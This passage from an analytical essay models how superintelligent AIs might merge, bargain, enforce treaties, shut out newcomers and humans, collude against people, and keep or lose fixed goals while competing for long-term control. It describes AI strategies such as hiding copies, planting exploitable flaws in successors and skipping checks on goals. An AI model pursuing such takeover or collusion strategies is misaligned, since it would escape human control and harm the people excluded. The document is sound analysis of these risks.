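Linear utilities also make the merger very sensitive to how the parties measure utility. Doubling every number in B's utility function would not change any choice B makes by itself, but in the merger it would raise B's effective weight from 0.4 to 0.8 and switch the whole resource from A's goal to B's. A discovery that let B's goal get twice as much out of each unit of resource would have the same effect, even years after the merger. With logarithmic utilities, doubling B's numbers would only lower A's share from 60% to about 43%, and the discovery would not change the split at all, because getting twice as much out of each unit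 only adds a constant to the sum.

Equal weights do not solve the problem either, since every split then gives the same total and the merged AI has no reason to prefer one. A and B could fix the split in advance and build it into the new AI's goal. Alternatively, they could draw lots to decide whose goal the new AI will pursue, with a 58% chance for A and 42% for B. If their utilities are linear, each values the draw exactly as much as the Nash split.

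The trap is less serious when the parties want different resources. A might value the land at 9 and the sea at 1, while B values the land at 1 and the sea at 9. If each took half of both, each would get 5. A merged AI with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would give A the land and B the sea, which is worth 9 to each. Mergers therefore offer the most to AIs that value different resources, and they are hardest to design for AIs that want the same matter and energy for different purposes.

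### When the parties hold different beliefs

Fixed weights also fail if the parties make different predictions. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

Splitting the cake in half gives each of them 20. They could instead tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this policy because each expects to win the bet.

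No robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities after seeing the cake can give them both 27. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot cuts the cake in half. Alice gets the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds, and Bob gets it if her weight is below one third. The cake's colour makes no difference, because when the robot decides, the colour doesn't affect how much either of them enjoys the cake.

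Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent must judge how well each action serves a party by that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's original weight by the probability that the party had given to what the agent has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, the weights become 0.9 to 0.1, and Alice gets the whole cake.

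This corrects Dai's passing suggestion that the merged AI could average the original AIs' beliefs as well as their utility functions. With equal weights, such a robot would consider red and green equally likely, cut the cake in half and give Alice and Bob 20 each.

These changes in weight can compound. Suppose A gives a 60% probability to each thing the merged AI observes, while B gives it 50%. Each observation then multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by 1.2, so after 50 observations the ratio has grown about 9,100-fold. A merger that began with equal weights may therefore end up serving only the party that predicted the world better.

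Such an agent can still be described as having a fixed goal. Critch and Russell show that it acts as if someone had flipped a weighted coin at the start to decide whether it lives in A's world, where only A's goal counts, or in B's. Each observation is evidence about how the coin landed, so the balance between the two original goals changes even though the rule stays the same.

Superintelligences might disagree less than Alice and Bob. Fearon cites Harsanyi's argument that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same beliefs. If A and B did, the weights would never change. But to reach the same beliefs, they might have to share information that each would rather keep secret until the deal is safe.

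Critch and Russell's theorem also assumes that the parties will uphold the contract after the bets are settled. Alice agrees to the policy because she expects a red cake. If the cake is green, she has a reason to take it from the robot by force.

### Making a deal binding

A merger is safe only if neither side can gain by backing out halfway. Two superintelligences, A and B, could negotiate the design of a new AI, build it at a site they both watch, and hand over their resources in small steps, so that neither has ever given up much more than the other. Both would then shut down. A might still hide a copy of itself or give the new AI a flaw that only A knew how to exploit. No automatic test can correctly judge every possible program, but A and B only need a design simple enough for both to check.

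Dai suggests that minds that can't build a joint successor could each modify themselves to pursue the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that they have all done so. This could reduce many minds to two blocs but might stop there, since nobody would be left to act as the third party.

AIs might also cooperate by showing each other their code. In a one-off game where each player does better by cheating, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical and cheats otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another. But a real AI could show code that it does not run, and showing its real code might reveal to an enemy how to attack it. The two sides could instead send small negotiating programs to a sealed computer that reveals only the agreement the programs reach. Both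 sides would still have to trust the computer, and something would have to enforce the agreement.

A treaty enforced by AI requires less than a full merger. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill suggests that two countries could train an AI to enforce a treaty between them, using the same methods a dominant power would use to enforce a constitution. They would also have to verify that every military and police AI on both sides obeys the treaty. He thinks this would be possible in principle if researchers learned to read an AI's goals from its internal workings. Such a treaty would not have to last forever, but both countries might want one to avoid war or economic conflict.

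The fictional scenario *AI 2027* describes a deal of this kind, in which an American AI and a Chinese AI jointly design a successor to enforce a treaty between their countries. If the enforcer controls all the important weapons, the world is already a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if the members keep separate goals and property.

Verification matters because even rational rivals may fail to stop competing when they don't trust each other. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a model, "Racing to Ruin", in which two firms choose between stopping and continuing a dangerous race. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing course alone. At high levels of trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small. Clark concludes that slowing AI development would require companies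 to share information and submit to checks, as in nuclear arms control. Superintelligences that could not inspect each other would face the same difficulty as the firms in the model.

### Why members would keep newcomers out

Once several AIs have divided control, each has a reason to keep the group closed. If three members share resources equally, a fourth with a goal of its own would reduce each share from a third to a quarter. The original three may intensely dislike each other's goals and still agree that nobody else should join. European states fought one another repeatedly during the colonial period, yet they divided most of Africa among themselves without giving African states a share.

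If the members build a joint enforcer, its duties will include keeping newcomers out. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a dominant institution that most of the world's powers might set up together, and this institution could be such an enforcer.

Without a joint enforcer, a large group may find it harder to keep newcomers out than a small one. Suppose all members, including any newcomer, get equal shares, and stopping a newcomer uses 3% of all resources. With three members, each would lose about 8.3% of the total to a newcomer, so any one of them would spend the whole 3% if it had to. With 20 members, each would lose only about 0.24%. All 20 would still gain by splitting the 3%, but none would spend it alone, and each might wait for the others to act.

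A member may also want to bring in a newcomer that shares some of its goals. If one of three equal members sponsors a fourth with exactly the same goal, that goal's share of the resources rises from a third to half. Even a newcomer with mixed goals can be worth sponsoring. If it devotes a fraction w of its quarter to the sponsor's goal, that goal gets 1/4 + w/4 of the resources, which is more than a third if w is more than a third. The other two members' shares fall to a quarter either way, so they would want to veto the newcomer.

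A member that expects to lose power has a further motive to sponsor a newcomer, which could become its ally in a war. It would have to offer the newcomer a good share, and could not be sure the newcomer would stay loyal. The others would have to watch for secret sponsorship, which is difficult if each member is free to build copies of itself, because a sponsored newcomer can look like an ordinary copy. The members might therefore need to inspect one another's successors as well as everyone outside the group.

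Members might accept a newcomer that adds more than it takes. Suppose three members have 90 units between them, and a newcomer would bring the total to 130. Split equally, each original member's share would rise from 30 to 32.5. But a superintelligence could often get the same benefit without giving away a share of control, by copying the newcomer's technology or building a specialist that shares its own goals.

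Dai's later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, argues that AIs able to merge would no longer need laws to keep peace among themselves, so humans might not be able to rely on such laws for protection. The post quotes and replies to Hanson's suggestion that humans could live comfortably among far more capable robots, much as retired people live on their savings, if the robots respected everyone's property under the same law.

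Dai also argues that an AI might be shut out of a merger because humans can control it. If people can turn an AI off or change its goals, it seemingly can't merge with an AI that doesn't accept such control, because the merged AI couldn't both accept and reject it. The AIs that are safest for humans might therefore be the least able to join the ruling group. This problem arises only if the AIs merge fully. Under a treaty, human-controlled AIs could keep their own territory if they could defend it or the enforcer protected it.

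### What could break a settlement

A settlement can fail even if both sides are rational and war would be wasteful. The table shows several changes, made one at a time, to the example in which A has a 60% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of resources.

| Situation | What A expects from war | What B expects from war | Resources to divide in peace | Can a division satisfy both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
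| Original example | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.00 | Yes |
| B believes it has a 70% chance of winning | 0.48 | 0.56 | 1.00 | No |
| Striking first raises either side's chance by 15 percentage points | 0.60 | 0.44 | 1.00 | No |
| Deterring attack uses up 30% of resources | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.70 | No |

Rational opponents usually disagree about who would win because one side has strengths the other can't see. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew the quality of its own largely untested army. Russian leaders thought Japan was too weak to attack and refused to compromise. Japan could not persuade them by announcing that it was strong, because they had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

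A superintelligence that has found a flaw in its rival's software can prove its strength by revealing the flaw, but the rival will then repair it. The two could instead build an inspector together and give it their secrets, if both were sure that it would reveal only the odds of victory. Without such an inspector, one of them might start a limited war to show what it can do.

First-strike advantages can make peace harder to keep even if neither side hides anything. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, although each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings can't keep them honest, because whoever is shot can't retaliate later. Fearon doubts that this alone has made peace impossible between states, because the European powers of 1914 had already lived at peace with the same weapons. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly narrow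 the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, which makes other problems harder to solve. But superintelligences might have much larger first-strike advantages than those states did, particularly if a successful cyberattack could disable every copy of a rival at once.

The lecture notes *The Causes of War* list the resources needed to keep the peace as a separate reason for rational actors to fight. In the last row of the table, A and B use so many resources to deter each other that peace leaves them less to divide than war would. This is an argument for merging, since a single agent does not need to defend itself against its former rivals.

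Unequal growth may be the hardest problem for superintelligences that are still improving quickly. Suppose everyone expects A's chance of winning a war against B to rise from 60% to 90% within a year. B can expect 32% of everything from war today but only 8% from war next year, so A will then be able to demand up to 92%. A could try to prevent war by letting B use all the resources until then. But if B cares about the next million years, one year of extra resources is worth almost nothing to it, so it attacks now.

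A would like to promise not to use its future strength, but B has no way to hold it to that promise. Fearon explains preventive wars this way, and Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power also underlie several other commitment failures. Peace is easier to keep if A's power grows more slowly. If B expected A to keep sharing the gains from peace equally, B would tolerate a rise in A's chance of winning to 72.5%, at which point B's share would fall to the 0.32 it could get by fighting now.

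A binding deal could prevent this war, and A would benefit from it even though it expects to grow stronger. If B attacks now, A can expect only 0.48, but A could get as much as 0.68 from a permanent settlement. But the two sides would have to finish building and checking the enforcer before the balance shifted. If B expects to be helpless in one year, a treaty that takes two years to verify would come too late.

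Each side can also improve its bargaining position by making war worse for the other. Suppose A arranges to destroy enough if it loses that B would inherit only 40% of present resources instead of 80%. B's expected share from war falls from 0.32 to 0.16, and A's share under the Nash solution rises from 0.58 to 0.66. If B makes the same threat, A's share falls to 0.54, and a war that starts by mistake would destroy 60% of present resources. Superintelligences that foresaw this might agree to bargain from the odds before anyone made a threat, but each would have some reason to prepare its weapons before the talks began.

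Some goals leave little or nothing to bargain over. If A wants an island covered in forest, B wants it bare, and neither cares about anything else, any change that pleases one displeases the other by the same amount. No deal can then leave both of them better off than war would.

Other goals are all-or-nothing. An AI might assign a utility of 1 to ruling all of whatever resources exist and 0 to every other outcome, so half the world would be worth nothing to it. Fearon observes that opponents can often get around such problems. He mentions Mafia bosses who used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among their families, and suggests that rival claimants to a throne could in principle take turns.

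Suppose A and B both want an object that they cannot divide and would value 20% less after a war, which A has a 60% chance of winning. Fighting would be worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B, while a lottery with the same odds would be worth 0.60 and 0.40. But if B loses the lottery, it has nothing, and it could still expect 0.32 from a war. Powell argues that a bargaining range exists even for things that can't be divided, which makes this a problem of enforcement. If A and B care only about ruling, however, and not about how much is left to rule, war is also worth 0.60 and 0.40 to them, so they have no reason to prefer the lottery.

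### Rivals that continue to compete

Superintelligences at peace with one another might also still compete a good deal. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models several equally strong ASIs that care nothing for human welfare. Each can take whatever it likes from the people in its own area, but none can take anything from another ASI. They compete because people can move from one area to another.

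In Thompson's model, an ASI that takes everything gets a large income only once, because people then move much of their production to a rival that takes less. They stay with an ASI that takes a moderate amount. Suppose taking everything brings in 10 the first year and 2 in every later year, while moderation brings in 6 every year. The moderate ASI gives up 4 in the first year to gain 4 in every later year, so an ASI chooses moderation if it values next year's income at least half as much as this year's. Thompson expects ASIs to be patient enough for this, because a digital mind that can be backed up has no natural lifespan.

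Thompson assumes this rivalry and does not explain why the ASIs would maintain it. He recognises that they might collude, which would leave people with nowhere to go, and the patience he expects would make collusion easier. Suppose two ASIs each rule people who produce 100 units a year, and agree to take 60. If one lowers its demand to 50, everyone moves to it and it collects 100 that year. The other then lowers its demand too, and competition leaves each with 20 a year. The ASI that broke the agreement has gained 40 once and loses 40 in every later year, so an ASI that is patient enough for moderation in the earlier example is also patient enough to collude.

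Collusion is harder in a larger group. With ten ASIs, one that broke the agreement would attract the people of the other nine and collect 500 in the first year. Each ASI would therefore keep the agreement only if it valued next year's income at least about 92% as much as the same income this year. A patient ASI might still keep it if it could tell when another was cheating.

Even if their rivalry continues, Thompson's ASIs could form a closed group, since they compete for people without admitting new powers or changing their own goals. But they might not keep equal shares of control. An ASI that attracts more people gains more resources, and if its goal is what allows it to take less than its rivals, it gains power because of that goal, without a war or a broken treaty.

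## Whether competition would favour AIs whose goals change

If an AI's goal affects how fast it grows, power will gradually pass to the AIs whose goals make them grow fastest. AIs with a particular goal could start out controlling a third of the world and end up with almost none of it.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a future evolutionary if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, and gives the rise of farming as an example. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. But early farmers were more malnourished and diseased, and most people would probably have rejected the change given the choice. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming anyway.

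One argument is that competition among superintelligences should favour goals that help their holders gain power. An objection is that an agent with any long-term goal can copy the most competitive strategy and use its gains to pursue that goal later. The response is that the agent must also make sure its successors still share its goal, which takes time and resources that a rival less concerned about its successors' goals can save.

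### Copying the most competitive strategy

Suppose the forest-planting AI competes with an AI that wants to own as many factories as possible. If the forest AI plants trees every year while its rival reinvests everything, the rival outgrows it. A forest AI that foresees this will build factories at the same rate and plant its trees after the competition ends. The two AIs then grow equally fast, so the difference between their goals doesn't affect which one gains power.

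Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman, who made it in 2012, and Paul Christiano, who developed it in 2013. Christiano (2019) discussed the premise behind it in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The name comes from a game theory argument about games in which an extra move can never hurt a player. If the second player in such a game had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

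Christiano applied the idea to people competing with an AI that does not share their goals. If people control 99% of resources and the AI controls 1%, they can divide their share into 99 parts, each as large as the AI's, and use the AI's strategy with each part. They should then keep 99% on average, and they could do better by working together to shut the AI down. This assumes that people can turn any good plan for a particular long-term goal into a plan for gaining influence that is useful for almost any goal, such as control of energy, money and computers.

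People may be unable to copy a strategy that they don't understand. Superintelligences of similar ability would have less trouble copying each other's strategies, but they would still need to be patient. An AI that wants trees this year has to spend resources on trees this year, so it falls behind. After a thousand years of competition, the most influential agents should be those that cared from the start about what would happen in a thousand years. This favours patient AIs over impatient ones, whether they want factories or forests.

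The forest AI also needs the competition to end. It falls behind if it plants trees while its rival is still growing, but its goal has no effect on the world if it never plants any. Copying preserves a goal's influence only if the AI can eventually spend its resources without losing its position.

### The cost of keeping successors loyal

The forest AI may redesign itself many times before it plants anything, and it has to make sure that each new version still wants forests. An AI that wants powerful successors but doesn't care what goals they have can use each new design at once. It can also copy itself more freely, while an AI that isn't sure its distant copies will stay loyal may make fewer of them.

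Something similar could happen among human developers. Those who want to keep their AIs under control have to do new safety work whenever the design of AI changes. Others may have values they think are easy to pass on, such as filling the universe with one simple kind of pleasure, or they may only want academic fame within a few years. They can release each new AI without waiting for this work, and its copies can quickly take over work that people and better-controlled AIs were doing. Even if the careful developers' property on Earth were secure, their share of total wealth would shrink because most new wealth would go to the others.

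History suggests that competition among humans works against fixed values. Many countries founded colonies that later broke away, and some of those colonies became very influential, which also extended their founders' influence. Today's most powerful societies are not the ones that try hardest to make all their members hold the same values. This history is weaker evidence about AIs. No government can inspect its citizens' values or make exact copies of its most loyal officials, so keeping values the same may be far harder for a society than for an AI.

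An agent is autopoietic if its actions tend to increase the number and influence of agents like itself. A paperclip maximiser that first builds a million AIs with the same goal is autopoietic, and so is an AI that values its descendants for their own sake. The most effective autopoietic agents will control the future almost by definition, so it matters how closely their successors resemble them. Checking this resemblance slows an agent's growth, but an agent that never checks will have fewer successors like itself. The most competitive agents may therefore check less than they could.

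For example, an AI might have these options:

| Amount of checking | Successors per generation | Share that keep the goal | Successors that keep the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Moderate | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |
| Near-perfect | 5 | 99.9% | 5.0 |

After ten generations, moderate checking produces about 38 times as many AIs with the original goal as either of the other options. But if the disloyal successors multiply at the same rate, only about 35% of the tenth generation still have that goal. The strategy that produces the most AIs with the original goal therefore also produces many with other goals, and competition can then select among them.

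These figures are invented, and the result depends on them. If near-perfect checking reduced the number of successors only from 10 to 9.9, it would be the best option, and about 99% of the tenth generation would keep the original goal. Competition favours imperfect loyalty only if thorough checking substantially reduces the number of successors.

An AI that accepts any successor may end up with some that are less tolerant. One of them might want only forests and start checking that its own successors want the same. Selection can build up a trait only if it passes from one generation to the next, so tolerant AIs become more common only if tolerance is easier to pass on than a preference for forests. It may well be easier, since many different designs count as tolerant. But an AI that reliably passes on the goal of having many powerful successors has a fixed utility function, though a very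 broad one. Competition could therefore leave an AI with a fixed goal in control, although nobody would have chosen that goal.

### How a small cost adds up

Suppose two groups of AIs grow at steady rates, and checking lowers the careful group's yearly growth by c. After t years, the ratio of the careless group's resources to the careful group's has grown by a factor of e^(ct). If c is one percentage point (0.01), the ratio grows by a factor of e^10 (about 22,000) in 1,000 years. A careless group that starts with a millionth of the careful group's resources catches up after about 1,400 years, when e^(0.01t) reaches a million.

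At these rates, a careless rival with 0.0001% of the world's resources could overtake even a ruler with the other 99.9999% in less than 1,600 years.

The calculation assumes there is enough room to grow. If the groups grow by 5% and 4% a year, the careful group has to become 10^24 times larger before the careless group catches up. The Sun gives off only about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity now uses. If power is the resource that matters and nobody leaves the solar system, the careful group will use almost all of the Sun's output after about 770 years, and the careless group will have about 0.2% of the total.

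The outcome depends mostly on how much checking slows growth relative to the overall growth rate. If checking lowered growth only from 5% to 4.95%, the careless group would gain 36% on the careful group before the power ran out. A small difference in growth could matter more if the groups expanded into space, but its effect would still be limited.

### When the careless stop gaining ground

A barrier to entry could keep careless rivals from starting. It would have to be very tight, since a group with a millionth of the resources might eventually win. It would also have to cover the rulers' own successors, because an AI they built without proper checks could become a careless rival.

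Fixed shares of resources would remove the reward for growing faster. Suppose two superintelligences agree to divide all resources 60 to 40, and each must hand over anything it gains beyond its share. The one with 60% still uses some of its resources on its checks, so it may have slightly less left for forests each year, but its share never falls. Secure borders would have the same effect once every resource had an owner.

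The cost of checking could also fall towards zero. In each row of this table, it starts at one percentage point of yearly growth:

| How the cost changes | Careless group's relative gain after 1,000 years | Time for a rival with a millionth to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| It never falls | 22,000-fold | 1,400 years |
| It falls to a half after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300, and so on | 11-fold | 100 million years |
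| It halves every 100 years | 4.2-fold | Never |

The careless group's relative gain still grows without limit if the careful group's growth disadvantage shrinks too slowly. If that disadvantage halves every century, the total gain never exceeds about 4.2-fold, and a careful group that started with a large majority keeps it.

Even a limited total delay can put a careful AI at a large disadvantage. Suppose resources double every six months, and each of 50 major redesigns delays the careful AI by one month. It ends up 50 months behind, and a careless AI that started with the same resources now has about 320 times as many. The careful AI has kept its goal but has only 0.3% of their combined resources.

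Checking is likely to put an AI at the greatest disadvantage while technology is changing fast, because new resources and new kinds of design give it the most reason to hurry, and unfamiliar designs are the hardest to check. Both problems ease once an AI has few discoveries left to make.

Assadi suggests that selection might instead become stronger when technology stops changing. Many countries today have practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. This may be because technology changes too quickly for the most competitive practices to spread everywhere before something else becomes advantageous. A long period without new technology would give the most competitive practices more time to spread.

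In a settled world, competition would have longer to act on any remaining difference in growth, but the difference due to checking might have disappeared. A patient AI that had kept its goal until then could probably continue to keep it. But an AI that spent a tenth of its income on trees every year would still grow more slowly than one that reinvested everything.

### World government, coordination and defence

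Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that continued evolution could gradually eliminate every kind of being that people care about, while still producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation. He thought that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits succeed, which would require a singleton. If a single country taxed careless growth within its borders, careless competitors elsewhere would outgrow it, but a singleton would have no outside competitors.

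Assadi lists three conditions that could each in principle halt the process: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a strong advantage for defence. A world government could ban practices that help their users compete but do harm in the long run. But it might not do so, and it might not last. Even a government that lasted a million years before splitting into competing states would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time before Earth becomes uninhabitable.

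Independent actors sometimes make and enforce rules without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of fishing licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places and moved one spot along each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers did all the monitoring and enforcement themselves.

Superintelligences could similarly agree that everyone must check new designs to the same standard. But a superintelligence might be able to hide that it had skipped its checks, whereas a fisher can easily see a boat in the wrong place. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest that asked for code that seemed to verify nuclear warheads honestly but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program accepted objects that contained very little fissile material. An agreement on checking would need inspection tools that no member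 could corrupt in this way.

If defence were much easier than attack, AIs would not need an agreement. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andaman Islands, long kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Likewise, an AI that wanted to plant forests could stop competing and plant them if nobody could invade it. It would keep what it already owned, but faster-growing AIs could still take everything that nobody had claimed. It might also have to compete hard until it was safe, and some AIs would not be willing to wait.

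Assadi estimates a minimum probability for an evolutionary future by assuming that one is inevitable if all three conditions fail. The minimum is the chance of no world government, multiplied by the chance of no strong coordination given no world government, and by the chance of no strong defensive advantage given neither of the others. If each of these chances is 50%, an evolutionary future is at least 12.5% likely. If the three chances are equal, the minimum falls below 1% only when each condition is more than 78% likely to hold, given that the previous ones failed.

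These figures leave out the possibility that humanity goes extinct or uncontrolled AIs seize power first. If there is a 20% chance of one of those outcomes, the 12.5% becomes 10%. This matters here because the claim predicts an AI takeover. If one AI takes over, it becomes the world government. If several do, the same three conditions determine whether competition continues among them.

### Hanson's reply to MacAskill

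William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argues that advanced AI could let a ruling group fix its values indefinitely, because software can be copied exactly and doesn't have to die. Robin Hanson replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that the book mixes up two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power with stable values could take over the world and forbid any departure from them. Or competition could continue without a ruler in a stable universe until the values best suited to it became the most common.

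Hanson argues that immortality is not enough to bring about the first outcome. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete constantly. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change. Software doesn't die either, but programmers change what it does, and it decays. He thinks MacAskill's argument requires a power that somehow keeps its values stable and also takes over. In his view, the only scenario in the book that comes close is Bostrom's, which depends on the kind of rapid rise that Hanson argued against in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky.

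Hanson's examples show that a long life guarantees neither control nor stable values. But bacteria make errors when they copy themselves, and firms and nations have to replace their people, so these examples are weaker evidence about an AI that corrects copying errors and regularly restores its original version. To argue that such an AI's goal would also change, Hanson has to rely on his separate doubt that designers can keep an AI's values in a part of the system that stays the same while everything else changes.

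Competition without a ruler might not settle on one best set of values. Agents mostly have to adapt to other agents, so several arrangements could be stable, and which one emerges could depend on where the competition started. Humans still carry genes and habits of behaviour from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since. Some of the first superintelligences' values could survive in a similar way, but nobody could predict which ones, so no AI could count on its own surviving.

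MacAskill also wants to prevent competition from determining humanity's values before people have had time to think about them. He suggests international rules that would stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market. He would also like humanity to debate what a good society would be for a long time, perhaps centuries, before doing anything irreversible. He acknowledges the paradox that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

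Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates this danger. An organisation strong enough to limit competition between countries is also strong enough to impose its own values. Competition may eventually make values converge, but Hanson guesses that they would converge much faster under a central regulator. He suspects that many people favour regulation because they believe they already know the best values and fear those values would lose in open competition.

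This objection supports part of the claim about superintelligence. If the surest way to stop selection is to give someone enough power to control it, anyone who fears selection has a reason to create a singleton. A superintelligence with a fixed goal would have the same reason, since every year of open competition could reduce its share.

### Selection before and after a takeover

Both sides can accept that if loyal successors take no extra resources to build, patient agents with any goal can compete equally well, and that if ensuring loyalty always slows growth, careless agents win any open contest that lasts long enough. They disagree about whether ensuring loyalty slows an AI only at first or forever. If the AI can learn to build loyal successors and then reuse the method with almost no extra effort, it loses some ground early and then holds its position. If every new kind of mind brings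 a new problem, it keeps losing ground for as long as new kinds keep appearing.

Keeping a fixed goal seems likely to put an AI at a continuing disadvantage while AIs are still redesigning themselves quickly, but much less likely to do so after that. Selection is therefore most dangerous to a fixed goal in the early years, when several AIs may still be competing for control.

Selection is much less of a threat to a single ruler that has already secured control. It can spend a century checking one successor without losing ground, because no rival is growing faster. Selection among its own divisions could change its goal only if a division with a different goal got past the ruler's checks and resets, and growing faster would not be enough to do that.

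A closed set of rulers is more exposed. Suppose three superintelligences start with equal resources, and one gains a percentage point of yearly growth by skipping its checks against goal change. After a century it has about 58% of their combined resources, and after five centuries nearly 99%. By then it may no longer have the goal it started with. To prevent this, the careful members would have to fix everyone's shares, inspect one another's successors or act against the careless one while they were still stronger.

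Selection can also decide who takes control in the first place. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are racing to build the first superintelligence, and the careful one is equally likely to be anywhere from three months ahead to three months behind. If neither pauses, each has an even chance of winning. If the careful developer stops for a month to check its AI's goal, it wins only if it was more than a month ahead, and the chance of that is one in three. If the check also has only an even chance of success, the chance that a superintelligence with the intended goal takes over is one in six.

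Assadi warns that competition may change the competitors' values before anyone can stop it. Whoever then takes control can preserve only the values that remain. An AI that won by redesigning itself carelessly would have good reason to check its successors thoroughly once in charge, but it would be protecting whatever goal it had by then.

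## How distance, time and alien civilisations limit control

To control the future indefinitely, a ruling AI has to avoid failure every year. Even a tiny yearly risk adds up over a very long time, and some of the danger comes from places too far away for the AI to watch.

### What lasting for ever requires

The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that control ends, given that it has lasted so far. The chance that control survives until time t is exp(−∫h dt), with the integral taken from the start to t. At a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, control has a 37% chance of lasting a century but about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

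A ruler that wants a 90% chance of surviving can accept a total hazard of about 0.105. This allows about one chance in ten million of failure each year over a million years, or one in ten trillion over a trillion years. The ruler has a chance of lasting for ever only if the total stays finite, so its hazard rate must fall quickly enough. A rate proportional to 1/t² does this, but one proportional to 1/t falls too slowly.

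The ruler could not confirm such a low risk from its own record. With a yearly risk of one in 300, it would have only a 4% chance of lasting a thousand years, so lasting that long would be good evidence of a lower risk. But with a yearly risk of one in 10,000, it would have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, and that risk is still a thousand times too high for a ruler that wants to last a million years. It would have to rely instead on theory, simulations and tests of its separate parts.

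Under MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity, in which each secure period is twice as long as the last, a government with a constant 5% chance of failing per period has a hazard rate that falls only in proportion to 1/t. Starting from 10 years, it needs 17 periods to pass a million years and 37 to pass a trillion. Its chance of surviving is 0.95^17, or 42%, for the million years and 0.95^37, or 15%, for the trillion. The table compares this with two cases in which the chance of failure falls:

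| Chance of failure in each period | Lasts a million years | Lasts a trillion years | Lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 42% | 15% | 0% |
| 5%, then a half of that, a third, a quarter, and so on | 84% | 81% | 0% |
| 5%, then a tenth lower each time | 66% | 61% | 60% |

The ruler in the second row is more likely to last a trillion years than the ruler in the third row, even though it is certain to fail eventually and the third-row ruler has a good chance of lasting for ever. If the universe can support a civilisation only for a limited time, the ruler in the second row is better off.

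In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill suggests that the risk of losing power will fall over time. New technology has often upset those in power, but he argues that this will stop at technological maturity, when a civilisation has discovered essentially everything it can. He compares history to roulette, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in the end.

He also suggests that the American founders may already have reached escape velocity. Their constitution has preserved some of their values for more than two centuries, and those values could last far longer if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds them into AI-enforced institutions. One long-lived constitution is weak evidence because many others failed early. France's first written constitution, adopted in 1791, lasted about a year.

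### Ruling across the galaxy

An AI that never left Earth could not keep control indefinitely unless it found a way to stop the Sun from destroying the planet. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that changes in the Sun will end plant and animal life in 1 to 2 billion years, and that the Sun will consume Earth in 7 to 8 billion. An AI could survive the first event but would otherwise have to leave before the second. If it settled only a few neighbouring star systems, messages between them would take only a few years, but others could claim the rest of the galaxy.

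The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a message can take 100,000 years to arrive and the reply can take as long again. The delay is effectively longer for an AI that thinks faster. If it thinks a million times as fast as a human, a signal from the Sun to the Earth takes the equivalent of 16 years, and one across the galaxy takes the equivalent of 100 billion. Distant parts of the AI would therefore have to act alone.

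Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is possible even if distant settlements don't hear from each other. If every expedition carries the same goal and has stable values, with error correction to protect its data, each settlement can stay true to the original goal. Settlements might still develop different methods. For example, two settlements that both want forests might meet after 50,000 years and disagree about which trees to plant. They could resolve the disagreement with a procedure that both had carried from the start, such as testing both kinds of tree and planting the one that grows better.

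But a central authority could no longer interpret the goal for everyone, so each settlement would need its own interpreters, and these might reach different answers to questions nobody had foreseen. If an AI settled 10 billion stars and each settlement had a one-in-a-million chance of adopting a different goal, about 10,000 would do so. The AI would then depend on neighbouring settlements to notice and respond.

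### A race at the frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes an expansion that no one controls. Colonists settle a star, build up resources, and launch "seeds" towards other stars. Whoever reaches a star first gets it. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on them, and that the expansion lasts long enough for selection to determine behaviour at the frontier. Under these assumptions, the colonists who can sustain the highest average speed take over the frontier.

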